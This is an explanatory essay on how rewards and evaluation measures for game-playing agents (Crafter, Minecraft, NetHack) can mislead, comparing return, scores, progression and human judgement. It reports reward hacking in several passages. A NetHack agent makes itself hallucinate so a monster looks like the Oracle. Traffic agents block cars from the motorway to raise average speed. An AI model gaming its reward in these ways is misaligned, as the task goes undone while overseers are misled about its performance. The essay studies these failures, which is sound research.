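Adding a reward that the benchmark doesn't count can also raise an agent's results on the benchmark. To make its recordings, *CrafterDojo* trained two expert agents for ten billion steps on Crafter's usual reward plus a 10-point penalty for dying. One of them, the gathering expert, also earned 0.1 for each item added to its inventory.

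The 10-point penalty for dying addresses agents' habit of walking into lava, which Naderi and colleagues found. At the experts' discount factor of 0.99, a ripe plant 500 steps away adds less than 0.01 to the discounted return, about a fifteenth of what a single health point is worth now. The penalty gives an agent a reason to stay alive, and it then has time to find a diamond or wait for a crop.

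*CrafterDojo* measures the effect on imitators, networks that learn to copy an expert's recorded actions from images. Each imitator trained on a similar number of recorded frames and played 100 test episodes.

| Reward the expert learned from | Crafter score (%) | Steps per episode | Tools made again per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter's usual reward | 77.7 | 324 | 0.2 |
| The same, with the penalty for dying | 97.8 | 7,191 | 7.6 |
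| With the penalty and 0.1 per item | 94.2 | 5,398 | 39.5 |
| Recordings from both experts with the penalty | 97.7 | 6,320 | 20.0 |

The score rose by 20 points when the expert's reward included a penalty that neither return nor the score counts. Each row describes an agent that copied an expert, so some of the gap could arise because some behaviour is easier to copy, but *CrafterDojo* also reports that the penalty made the experts live longer and score higher. Averaged over four training runs, the experts reached a return of 96.1% and a score of 97.3%. An agent with that score must succeed at every achievement in at least 55% of episodes, including mining the diamond, which Naderi and colleagues' agent did in 35% of episodes after the same number of steps. The two projects used different networks, so the penalty may not explain all of that difference.

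A low score under the usual reward was therefore a poor guide to what this learning method could do. But the penalty wasn't enough by itself. An imitator of an expert trained with the penalty for only 500 million steps scored 64.8%, less than the imitator of an expert fully trained without the penalty.

The reward for items shows that a small addition can change behaviour with little effect on the usual measures. Its designers subtracted 0.1 for every item placed, so that an agent couldn't gain 0.1 each time it placed a stone and picked it up again. They didn't penalise crafting, because they wanted agents to turn materials into tools. A second pickaxe of the same kind therefore still earned 0.1, although a player needs only one. The imitator of the gathering expert remade tools about 40 times per episode, yet it scored less than four points below the imitator that remade them about eight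 times.

Agents with nearly equal scores could also differ in how useful they were later. *CrafterDojo* used the imitators as starting points for agents that follow instructions, and a simple planning program chose each agent's next step. The imitator of the expert with only the penalty had scored 97.8%, and the agent trained from it made an iron pickaxe in 28 of 100 episodes. The imitator of both experts had scored 97.7%, and its agent made one in 44. The difference between 28 and 44 is about 2.4 standard errors, counting only chance variation in the test episodes, so a difference between training runs could still explain part of it. The agent trained from the imitator of the gathering expert alone succeeded in only 11 episodes, so the habit of making tools helped only in combination with the other expert's behaviour.

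### Three prices for a Minecraft diamond

Researchers training agents to find diamonds in Minecraft have rewarded nearly the same chain of items very differently. The MineRL competition, which began in 2019, roughly doubled the reward along the chain, from 1 for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe, then gave 1,024 for a diamond. DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner and colleagues, 2023), received 1 for each of 12 milestones. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), or VPT, gave more for later items, but its rewards rose less steeply than MineRL's. A stone pickaxe earned 1, an iron pickaxe 4, and a diamond pickaxe, VPT's final goal, 8.

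Neither extreme matches the time the items take. *CrafterDojo* lists the median number of steps to obtain four of them, with figures from the VPT paper:

| Item | Median steps | Steps relative to a log | MineRL reward | DreamerV3 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 280 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 2,050 | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Iron ore | 6,540 | 23 | 64 | 1 |
| Diamond | 23,975 | 86 | 1,024 | 1 |

If difficulty is measured by time, which is only one sense of it, a diamond is worth about 86 logs. This is well below its value under MineRL's reward and far above its value under the flat reward.

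The reward assigned to each item affects how unreliable agents rank. Under MineRL's schedule, the eleven items up to and including the iron pickaxe are worth 547 in total, and the diamond brings this to 1,571. An agent that completes the chain in 35% of episodes and collects nothing in the others has an average return of 550, almost the same as the 547 of an agent that always makes an iron pickaxe but never finds a diamond. Under the flat schedule, the first agent averages 4.2 and the second 11, and the first would need to complete the chain in 92% of episodes to match the second.

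A steep reward schedule also makes a middling return less informative about what an agent can do. A MineRL return of 550 may come from an agent that reliably makes tools or from one that fails completely two times out of three. Under a flat schedule, a return of 11 out of 12 can come only from an agent that nearly always completes most of the task.

DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds without human examples, even though the diamond reward was only a twelfth of the maximum return. An agent can therefore pursue a milestone that makes up a small share of the total, because an agent that has already collected the first eleven rewards still gains by finding the twelfth. The size of that share matters much more to anyone who uses average return to measure progress towards diamonds.

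### Agents that never receive the game's reward

If an agent learns without the game's reward, its return can't be the result of learning to maximise that reward. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on Craftax-Classic with intrinsic reward alone. Their method learns which future states tend to follow from a given state and action, then rewards the agent for situations whose future states are hard to predict. Random flicker on a screen doesn't earn this reward for long, because it doesn't help the method tell one future from another.

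They evaluated the agent by the sum of its success rates over the achievements, which is the return without the health reward. It scored higher than random play and than agents trained with RND, ICM and E3B. These results appear only as curves. A higher sum could also come mainly from easy achievements, but the agent wasn't trained to collect them, so it had no incentive to perfect easy ones at the expense of hard ones.

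The result also qualifies the finding from Craftax that intrinsic rewards didn't help. Matthews and colleagues added them to a reward that agents were already collecting, and suggested that they distracted the agents. When Mohamed and colleagues removed the game's reward, the choice of intrinsic reward made a visible difference.

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) tried something similar in NetHack. A language model compared pairs of the game's short messages and labelled one in each pair as better for a player. The researchers used these labels to train a network that assigned a reward to each message, then trained an agent to maximise that reward. The agent reached a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. One of the lead authors later described it as more cautious than the score-trained agent, which tended to descend quickly, get surrounded and die.

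The comparison shows that an agent trained on the score failed to find a higher-scoring way of playing, which is a failure of learning, not of the schedule. It can't show that the language model's reward was a better definition of good play, because the researchers judged both agents by the score.

Motif also produced an example of a faulty reward. One task was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The task counted as complete when the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the player. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as random other creatures. When the researchers combined the task's reward with Motif's, the agent learned to make itself hallucinate and stand beside a monster until it looked like the Oracle. According to the same author, the agent pressed Enter repeatedly, which changed the hallucination without letting any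 game time pass, so the monster could not attack.

The Oracle agent would earn a near-perfect return without being able to survive a journey to the Oracle. More exploration made this failure possible, because a weaker agent would probably never have discovered the trick. In Craftax, by contrast, an agent that explored better would have earned more by playing better.

### Stronger agents and the habits of designers

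*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. The researchers built nine such rewards across four simulated settings, including road traffic and blood sugar control, and varied the size of the agent's network, its training time and how finely it could observe and act. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the intended one. In one traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten journeys but the reward was the cars' average speed. Larger networks learned to keep cars from joining the motorway, so those already on it moved fast while the others waited.

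In some of these settings, the two rewards rose together among weaker agents, then diverged suddenly once agents passed a certain level of ability. Return and the Crafter score agree closely among published agents, but most of those agents are far from perfect, so the agreement may not hold for stronger ones. Crafter has so far shown a milder version of the problem, since its strongest agents do well on both measures and the main fault that Naderi and colleagues found, walking into lava, barely lowers either.

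*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that reinforcement learning experts also make errors when they write rewards. Most practitioners surveyed for the paper said they design rewards by trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the trained agent behaves well. In a separate study, experts designed rewards for a small grid world in which an agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Many wrote rewards that did not express this goal. Others wrote rewards that worked for the learning algorithm they had used in testing but less well for another.

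Craftax's reward tiers came from a similar process. Matthews and colleagues raised the rewards for harder achievements after watching particular agents die in the dungeon. A method that could learn by itself that the dungeon is best left until last might not need the extra reward, but its return would still depend on weights chosen for agents that needed it.

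## NetHack: game points against progress towards winning

NetHack has a goal that all players recognise, unlike Crafter, where judging return means first deciding how much each achievement matters. Players win by offering the Amulet of Yendor to a god, which they call ascending. The game also keeps a separate points total, which researchers have often used as the reward. They can therefore check whether agents with more points are closer to winning.

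### What earns points

According to *BALROG*, players earn points by killing monsters, identifying objects, eating food, collecting gold and items, and ascending. The game's code gives four points for every experience point gained in a fight and 50 for each dungeon level below the first. Levels 21 to 30 bring another 1,000 points each.

For most of the game, fighting earns far more points than descending. A character needs 5,120 experience points to reach experience level 10. Earning them in fights adds 20,480 game points, while walking down to dungeon level 10 adds 450. An agent that stays near the entrance and kills whatever appears can therefore outscore one that explores, even though the Amulet is dozens of levels below. The points still reflect some progress, because fighting makes the character stronger, which helps if it later descends.

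Küttler and colleagues chose points as their interim measure because the total depends on depth, kills, gold and knowledge of objects, all of which tend to increase as a player progresses. Counting wins would not have helped in 2020, because none of the agents they trained won the game.

### Points in games that people won

Human records show that points and winning are only loosely related. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 6.98 million points in a sample of 20,000 winning games from the public server alt.org. It gives the lowest possible winning score as 12,200. A player who has been down to level 45 gets that many points from the depth rule alone, with 2,200 for 44 levels and 10,000 for levels 21 to 30.

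*BALROG* puts winning scores between a few hundred thousand and several million points. This range probably describes ordinary play, since the minimum winning score is far below it. The average winning score on alt.org may also be well above the typical one, because a few enormous scores can raise an average.

Some experts try to win with as few points as possible. A player who won with 12,200 points would have about 1/570 of the average winner's points for the same achievement. Even within *BALROG*'s range, one winner can have ten times as many points as another.

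Hambro and colleagues still regard points as a general sign of good play, and for most people they probably are. A player who reaches several million has almost certainly survived for a long time and killed many dangerous monsters. But points are a good sign only if players aren't trying to raise or lower the total for its own sake, and an agent trained on points is trying to raise it.

### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

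Hambro and colleagues organised the NetHack Challenge, in which entrants could submit trained networks, hand-written programs (which the organisers call symbolic) or a mixture. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median points, then by mean points. No entry ascended, so median points decided the order.

In the final round, each submission played 4,096 games with characters that varied between games. Agents did much better with sturdy characters, such as Valkyries and Samurai, than with Healers or Tourists. This mattered for the median score, which doesn't change when a score already above it improves. If the median is 2,000, raising a Valkyrie's score from 10,000 to 30,000 leaves it unchanged, while raising a Tourist's score from 500 to 3,000 can increase it.

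Some teams adapted to this by ending a game once it had passed a certain total, so as not to run out of evaluation time. Others kept their agents in the top levels of the dungeon. Judging by their records, two leading neural entries seem to have stayed on the first level except when a character teleported or fell through a hole. Staying near the top protects a weak character from dangerous monsters, but food runs out, and Hambro and colleagues think this helps explain why so many characters fainted from hunger and died.

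Hunger is still a problem for newer bots. In Kommersant's *Открытый код — то, что остается после закрытого ИИ* (2026), Vladislav Kurenkov, who leads an open research project on NetHack, calls it the second most common cause of death among the project's bots. He attributes these deaths to bots neglecting food thousands of turns earlier. An agent can keep collecting points during those turns, so its point total does not show that it is going to starve.

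The winning program, AutoAscend, was hand-written, with separate strategies for exploring, fighting, healing and eating. Its median score was about 5,300 points, which Hambro and colleagues describe as only just above a beginner's score. This was nearly three times the median of the best neural entry, RAPH, which used a trained network for combat and hand-written rules for everything else. RAPH's designers wrote that most of the points come from fighting.

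AutoAscend's best games went much further. About one in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000 points, and about as many reached dungeon level 10 or experience level 10, though a single game usually didn't reach all three marks. A character that dies with 30,000 points has more than twice the lowest possible score for a winning game. If its deepest dungeon level was the tenth, only 450 of those points came from descending.

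Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had raised their points at the expense of progress into the dungeon, and suggested that a future contest might record milestones instead. The use of points was only part of the cause, since ranking teams by their median result across a mixture of characters also rewarded protecting the weak ones. A contest ranked by median dungeon level might have produced the opposite fault, with weak characters such as Tourists rushing deeper until they died.

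### How BALROG measures progression

*BALROG* replaced points with a measure called progression, which it bases on recorded human games. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each dungeon level, find the human games that reached it and work out what share of them ended in a win.
2. Do the same for each experience level.
3. For each game an agent plays, look up the share for the deepest dungeon level it reached and the share for its highest experience level, and take the larger of the two.
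4. Average the results over all the agent's games.

For a single game, with d as the deepest dungeon level and x as the highest experience level, this gives

progression = max(p_D(d), p_X(x))

where p_D and p_X are the two sets of human win rates. *BALROG* sets both to 0% at level 1, where every game begins, and counts an ascension as 100%.

In the best single game in *BALROG*'s first results, Gemini-1.5-Pro, playing with images as well as text, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Its average progress score over five games was 0.48%, with a standard error of 0.48%. These figures can be equal only if four games scored zero, so the remaining game must have scored 5 × 0.48%, or 2.4%. This means that about one in 42 human games that reached the same level ended in a win, using whichever of the two levels gives the higher rate.

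Progression is still a return in the sense used for Crafter. It can only rise within a game, so a designer could give an agent each increase as a reward, and the rewards would add up to the final figure. But the relative weights of new dungeon levels and new experience levels now come from human win rates, and the weights increase steeply towards the end of the game.

### What a progression of 25% means

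A progression of 25% isn't a 25% chance of winning, because the game it describes has usually ended in death and can no longer be won. The average progression over many games isn't a win rate either, even for the people whose records produced the curve.

Suppose that 20 of 100 human games reach dungeon level 10 and five of those go on to win. Reaching level 10 is then worth 25% progression. If the other 80 games count as zero, the average progression is (5 × 100 + 15 × 25)/100, or 8.75%, although only 5% of the games were wins.

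The measure also works only if reaching a level indicates the same thing for an agent as for a person. People who get to dungeon level 10 have usually fought and collected equipment on the way, and their later wins depend on that preparation. An agent that runs downstairs and dies as soon as it reaches level 10 receives the same credit for depth. Because the formula takes a maximum, a low experience level never reduces the credit for a deep dungeon level. The agent also doesn't have to go down deliberately, since falling through a hole counts.

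Training on points led the agent in the Motif experiments to dive down the stairs, as some other agents do, but pursuing points led some Challenge teams to avoid the stairs altogether. The difference may be due to the agents' abilities, because 50 points for a staircase is a lot for an agent that can barely fight and very little for one that can kill monsters for hours.

The opposite shortcut, staying on the first level and fighting, also earns progression, because experience levels count as much as depth.

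### Points, progression and depth in the same games

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) reports points, progression and deepest dungeon level for the same games, so the three can be compared directly. It tests whether language models play better when they can call ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster, instead of choosing every command themselves. Fourteen models played with single commands, with 78 skills and with both, usually for 64 games each. The character was always a Valkyrie, and games stopped after at most 5,000 steps, too few for even an excellent player to have much chance of winning.

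On average, all three measures were higher with skills than with single commands. Points rose from 84 to 318, progression from 0.69% to 1.98%, and the deepest level reached from 1.19 to 2.88. The strongest model, GPT-5, reached level 4 in 84% of its games with skills and in 3% without them.

In the published figures, the rank correlation between points and progression is 0.98 across 41 of the 42 combinations of model and commands (excluding GPT-5 with both kinds of command). This is the same as the correlation between return and the Crafter score for the twenty published agents. The correlation between points and dungeon level is lower, at 0.87.

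Progression probably agrees so well with points because both reward fighting. With single commands, the model Gemma-4-31B averaged 171 points and a progression of 1.45%, but its average deepest level was 1.05, so it left the first level in at most about one game in 20. The much smaller Gemma-4-E2B, using skills, reached a deeper level on average, 1.86, but averaged only 54 points and a progression of 1.05%. This early in the game, a high correlation between points and progression isn't independent evidence that points measure progress towards the Amulet.

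Points and progression sometimes rank models differently. With both kinds of command, Gemma-4-31B earned more points than Qwen-3.5-27B (583 against 523) but had lower progression (3.16% against 3.65%) and reached a shallower level on average (3.89 against 4.52). The gaps in points and progression are about one standard error or less, so this reversal could easily disappear in another set of games.

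Training produced a clearer reversal. Cupiał and colleagues trained two smaller models with PPO, using the change in game points as the reward:

| Model and commands | Training on points | Points | Progression | Deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, single commands | none | 22.0 | 0.12% | 1.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single commands | yes | 203.1 | 1.54% | 1.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, skills | none | 178.4 | 1.59% | 2.48 |
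| Llama-3.1-8B, skills | yes | 549.5 | 3.45% | 4.85 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, single commands | none | 36.3 | 0.29% | 1.17 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, single commands | yes | 334.9 | 1.94% | 1.54 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, skills | none | 215.9 | 1.49% | 2.45 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, skills | yes | 674.5 | 4.36% | 5.51 |

With single commands, training multiplied each model's points by about nine but took it less than half a level deeper. The trained Qwen model with single commands beat the untrained one with skills on both points and progression, but its average depth was almost a full level less. That difference in depth is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Ranking these two agents by either points or progression would therefore give the wrong answer about which explores further.

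Under the depth rule, going down accounts for about 27 of the trained Qwen model's 335 points when it uses single commands, and about 225 of its 675 when it uses skills. Both versions had the same reward, so rewarding points did not by itself keep agents near the entrance. The skills included commands for exploring a level and taking the stairs, which made going down much easier to learn. One skill can also carry out many moves, so the agents with skills saw more of the game in the same number of training updates.

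### The best language-model agents of 2026

Progress on NetHack has been fast. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) presented NetPlay as the first language-model agent to play the game without any training on it. In *BALROG*'s first results, the best model, o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progression.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest progression so far in any game released with *BALROG*'s leaderboard was 20.61%, by GPT-6 Astra. The paper's own system keeps a complete record of what an agent has seen and done, which the agent searches by writing code. Fox, Wang and colleagues tested it on sets of five consecutive games, all in the same dungeon, with the record carried over from each game to the next.

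| Agent | How it played | Attempts | Best game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on *BALROG*'s leaderboard | separate games | 5 | 20.61% |
| GPT-5.2 with Glyphbox, an interface made for NetHack | separate games | 37 | 12.56% |
| GPT-5.6 with Fox and colleagues' record | first game of each set | 10 | 25.66% |
| GPT-5.6 with Fox and colleagues' record | up to five games in one dungeon | 10 sets | 40.8% |
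| Kimi K3 with Fox and colleagues' record | up to five games in one dungeon | 15 sets | 37.9% |

The first agent's 25.66% is its best result from ten games, and the other agent's 20.61% is its best from five. More attempts usually produce a better best result, so this lead isn't strong evidence that the first agent plays better on average.

The average results are better evidence that the record helps. For GPT-5.6, the best of five games averaged 24.5% with the record and 13.5% without it. In the first game, before there was anything to remember, the difference was small.

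The figures of 40.8% and 37.9% also measure progression only loosely. Human players normally enter a new dungeon each game, so their win rates come from games in which they didn't know where the stairs were. An agent that has already died in the same dungeon can go straight to them. Reaching a deeper level this way shows that the agent can learn from earlier games, but not that it is as well prepared as a person who reached that level in a new dungeon.

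### The first recorded wins

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a full game of NetHack. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that the model played a dwarven Valkyrie on the public server Hardfought and ascended after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt. Kenny believes this is the first recorded ascension by a language-model agent, and links to the server's record of the game. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) also announces an ascension, achieved at the software-testing company Antithesis.

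Kenny's result was a large change from 2021, when Hambro and colleagues knew of no bot that had won the current version of the game. Earlier bots had often made progress by exploiting weaknesses in the game that its developers later removed.

The same model's best game on *BALROG*'s leaderboard reached a progression of only 20.61%, so its results depend heavily on the setup. The leaderboard's standard agent sees its last 16 observations and has no tools. In Kenny's experiment, the model wrote its own software for playing, kept notes in files and could consult the game's source code. It also played one of the characters that the Challenge entrants did best with, whereas the entrants had to play every kind.

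Winning is the goal of NetHack, so a win counts as success whether points or progression is the better proxy. But a single win is weak evidence of reliability. If Kenny's three games each had the same chance of success, a first win on the third attempt would be consistent with any chance from about 1% to more than 80%. The chance may also have changed between attempts, because the model's software and notes could have improved.

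The Challenge's first criterion, the number of ascensions, could now distinguish between the best agents if researchers ran enough games under the same conditions. Agents that never win all score zero on it, so researchers will still need some measure of partial progress to compare them.

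## Testing other measures, and how to evaluate an agent trained on the reward

Alternatives to return need the same scrutiny as return. They also depend on their designers' choices, and some are more sensitive to luck than return is. Researchers have directly compared only a few of them with people's judgments of an agent's play.

### How the Crafter score depends on its list and on luck

The choice of achievements affects the Crafter score as well as the return. In Hafner's first results, PPO leads Rainbow on score, 4.6% to 4.3%, although Rainbow is much better at fighting. If Crafter had one more combat achievement, and each agent unlocked it as often as it defeats a zombie, Rainbow would lead by about 4.8% to 4.5% without either agent playing differently. Rainbow already leads on return, so the extra achievement would only widen its lead there.

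An agent's score depends on how many achievements the game lists. An agent that unlocked all 22 of Crafter's achievements in every episode would score 100%. If it unlocked the same 22 and no others in every episode of the full Craftax game, which lists 67, it would score only about 3.6%, and its return would be 9.7% of the maximum. An agent with a low Craftax score can therefore still be quite skilled, and scores from the two games aren't comparable.

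Luck matters most in short tests. If an agent that has never mined a diamond mines one in 20 episodes, its success rate goes from 0% to 5%, which multiplies 1 + S by 6^(1/22), or about 1.085. A score of 50% becomes 54%, while the return rises by 0.05 achievements. An agent whose true success rate for diamonds is 2% has about a one in three chance of mining at least one in 20 episodes, so this alone can easily make two tests of the same agent differ by four points.

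One lucky diamond has almost no effect on the score over a whole training run. A million steps contain about 1,600 episodes if each lasts around 630 steps, and one such diamond multiplies 1 + S by only 1.003. So the score is reasonably stable under Hafner's protocol, but not in small tests such as the groups of 20 human games or a trial of an expensive language model. Anyone who reports the score should also give the number of episodes.

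### What a deepest-milestone score leaves out

A simple way to measure depth is to record the furthest milestone an agent reaches. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in Minecraft and measured breadth in a separate task. In the depth task, language-model agents had an hour of game time to advance towards opening the portal to the game's final region. There are 22 milestones, worth from 10 points for a log to 300 for the active portal, and a run's score is the value of the highest one reached. In the breadth task, agents had two hours to obtain as many different types of item as they could. Each model played each task 50 times, five in each of ten worlds.

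Three mid-sized models were almost level on depth but far apart on breadth:

| Model | Depth score | Item types | Runs reaching a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 118.7 | 32% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 93.8 | 40% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 69.0 | 32% |

A single number for progress in Minecraft would have hidden one of these results. Separate tasks also specify whether each agent should go deep or collect widely, which avoids a problem with the human records in Crafter, where nobody knows which achievements the players were trying for.

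Breadth also depends on which items are listed as separate types. Oak planks and birch planks count as two types, and over 90% of the gap between each pair of these models comes from items made from surface materials. An agent can therefore gain a lot of breadth by crafting variations on wood and stone. Yi and colleagues checked for this by merging the variants into families and reached the same conclusions.

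Agents with the same average return can differ in reliability. An agent that gets a diamond in every run and no further would average 150 points, as would one that stops at an iron ingot (100 points) in three quarters of its runs and opens the final portal (300 points) in the rest. Because the average hides this difference, and because they chose the point values themselves, Yi and colleagues also report the share of runs that reach each milestone. Reporting only an agent's best run would hide even more about its reliability, since an agent with a 5% chance of a diamond per run has a 64% chance of finding at least one in 20 runs.

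An agent's tools can affect its depth score more than the choice of model does. In many Minecraft systems, a command to mine diamonds searches the nearby world data and walks the agent to ore it has never seen. When Yi and colleagues allowed this, the three models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs, instead of 32% to 40%, and their depth scores rose by 32 to 40 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model, had led them by about half that much when every agent had to search for itself. A depth score obtained with the usual tools therefore partly measures how well the tools find ore.

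Weighted stages can also record partial progress. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent in a shared survival game from 0 to 100 on each of survival, combat, building and crafting, then combines the four scores, weighting each area by how much content it has and how deep its prerequisites go. Like return, this weighted sum lets some achievements make up for others at set rates, and adding more dungeons would make combat count for more. The paper also keeps 24 diagnostic checks out of the total, such as whether an agent that enters a dungeon gets out alive, so that a high total can't hide a failure on one of them.

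### Comparing measures with human judgement

If a measure agrees with the ratings of people who watch an agent play, that is some evidence for the measure. In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two on short Minecraft tasks with up to four linked parts, some of which the instructions don't mention. A program checks whether the agent has completed each part, for example by looking for an item in its inventory. Annotators watched Claude Opus 4.6 attempt the tasks and rated its play from 1 to 5. Their average rating was close to 4 when the program detected that every part was complete and below 3 when it detected none.

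This support is limited because the annotators judged each milestone and compared their judgement with the program's result before giving the overall rating, so their ratings weren't independent of the milestone results. All the runs also came from one model. The ratings therefore show that completing more milestones correlates with better play by that model, but not that ranking different agents by milestones would match how people rank them.

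The choice of measure changes the ranking of models in their own results. GPT-5.4 completed more milestones than GPT-5.2 on average (42.9% against 41.6%) but finished fewer whole tasks (18.1% against 21.3%). The gap in finished tasks is about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two sets of runs as independent, so it could be due to chance. Even so, average milestone completion and the share of tasks finished measure different things. On the four-part tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53% of the milestones but only 12% of the tasks.

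Human judgement can also be the measure. The MineRL BASALT contest set four Minecraft tasks with no reward, including making a waterfall and building a house that suits its village. For the 2022 contest, 65 paid workers watched pairs of agents side by side and said which had done better. The TrueSkill rating system turned their choices into a rating for each agent, with a margin of uncertainty. The workers also answered narrower questions, such as which agent had done less harm to the village. This method suits tasks that nobody can define exactly, but it takes money and time. The ratings are also relative, so the top-rated agent may still have done the task badly.

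People and a program may disagree because they apply different criteria. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on data analysis for factories, in which a failed check should make the agent stop or change course. For example, if a measuring instrument proves unreliable, the agent shouldn't analyse its measurements. The program marked an agent wrong if it ran a forbidden analysis, whereas experts asked whether the final report relied on the result. In the sample the experts reviewed, agents handled 17% of failed checks correctly by the program's criterion and 50% by the experts'. Agents did much better by both criteria when the check passed, so the program and the experts agreed that agents are bad at stopping, though they disagreed about the size of the problem.

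### Testing a reward before training on it

Researchers can also judge a reward before training an agent on it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight simple checks for faults in a reward and applies them to published rewards for self-driving cars. It finds flaws in nearly all of these rewards and argues that the same ideas apply to performance measures.

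One useful check is to show people pairs of episodes, ask which is better, and see whether the reward agrees. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is the full record of what happened in an episode. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

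where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ those that tie only for the person. The result is 1 if the two always agree and −1 if they always disagree.

Suppose a person who cares about depth ranks four Crafter episodes from best to worst. The first takes the shortest route to a diamond and has ten achievements. The second ends with an iron pickaxe and has eleven. The third has twelve easy achievements, and the fourth has six easy ones. The four episodes make six pairs. The table gives each episode's return, excluding health rewards, under four reward schedules. Any achievement a schedule doesn't mention earns 1.

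| Reward schedule | Diamond | Iron pickaxe | Twelve easy | Six easy | Agree | Disagree | Tied | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every achievement earns 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond earns 3 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Diamond earns 5 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Diamond earns 5, iron pickaxe 3 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

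Crafter's own reward schedule matches this person's rankings no more often than chance. That doesn't make the schedule wrong, because someone who valued breadth would rank the episodes differently and might agree with it completely. The coefficient only measures how well a reward matches one person's preferences, so a report should describe who ranked the episodes and what they were asked to look for.

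The coefficient applies to a reward together with a discount factor. A reward schedule can match people's preferences when researchers use it to evaluate agents but not when an agent learns from it, because discounting leaves a distant diamond worth almost nothing. It's worth calculating the coefficient for both uses.

A perfect result on four episodes also proves little when somebody has adjusted the rewards until they fit. A fairer test uses many new episodes. With ten independent pairs and no ties, a reward that agreed with people only by chance would reach a coefficient of 0.6 or more about 5% of the time. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used 400 preferences to test how well the coefficient predicts which trained agents people will prefer in a racing game, and found the coefficient reliable only above a certain amount of data. The project's main experiments had collected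 ten preferences per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few to help.

The test can only catch faults that appear in the episodes people see. For CoastRunners, comparing a proper race with a few minutes of circling in the lagoon would have exposed the faulty reward, but someone would have had to think of circling first. Researchers should therefore repeat the test after training, with episodes from the new agent.

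### Recomputing a ranking in several ways

A ranking that survives several reasonable ways of combining the same results is more convincing than one that depends on a single formula. The Crafter score itself belongs to a family of formulas that differ only in the offset c:

exp((1/N) Σ ln(c + sᵢ)) − c

With c = 1 this is the Crafter score. For large c, ln(c + sᵢ) is close to ln c + sᵢ/c, so the result approaches the ordinary average of the success rates, which is the return without health. The offset c therefore controls how much extra weight rare achievements get, and nothing about Crafter requires it to be one percentage point.

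For PPO and Rainbow, the winner changes with the formula:

| Way of combining the success rates | PPO | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 21.1% | 23.5% |
| Geometric mean with an offset of 10 | 10.4% | 10.9% |
| Geometric mean with an offset of 1 (the Crafter score) | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary average without the two sapling achievements | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Achievements unlocked in at least half of episodes | 5 | 5 |

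The results don't show that either agent is better overall, although separate claims about fighting and toolmaking would hold under any formula. DreamerV2 is well ahead of both agents on return and score, so the choice of offset matters little in that comparison.

Peng and colleagues similarly measured the ability they cared about separately from the total reward. Their reward is a harmonic mean of four parts, including whether the agent used the right methods and got the right numbers, with deductions for misuse. It ranged from 0.379 to 0.662 across 13 agents, but each agent handled only 10% to 25% of the failed checks correctly. The agent with the highest rate, 25%, ranked eighth on reward. Peng and colleagues report that calculating the reward in other ways does not change their findings about individual decisions. Those findings come from the agents' actions, so a reader who objects to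 the harmonic mean can still use them.

Results from repeated attempts also need careful interpretation, because succeeding at least once shows what an agent can do at its best, not how reliable it is. The agents succeeded at 23% to 37% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but at only 10% to 29% of them every time.

### When a measure becomes the target

High return is weaker evidence of competence in an agent trained to maximise return than in one that wasn't. Training reinforces behaviour that raises the return, whether or not it involves the ability the designer had in mind. An agent that never received the reward wasn't trained towards such behaviour, so its high return is harder to explain without the ability. Return is still informative after training, since an agent that collects a diamond in every episode can mine diamonds, whatever it trained on. But a high total is doubtful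 evidence of the difficult skills it is supposed to represent.

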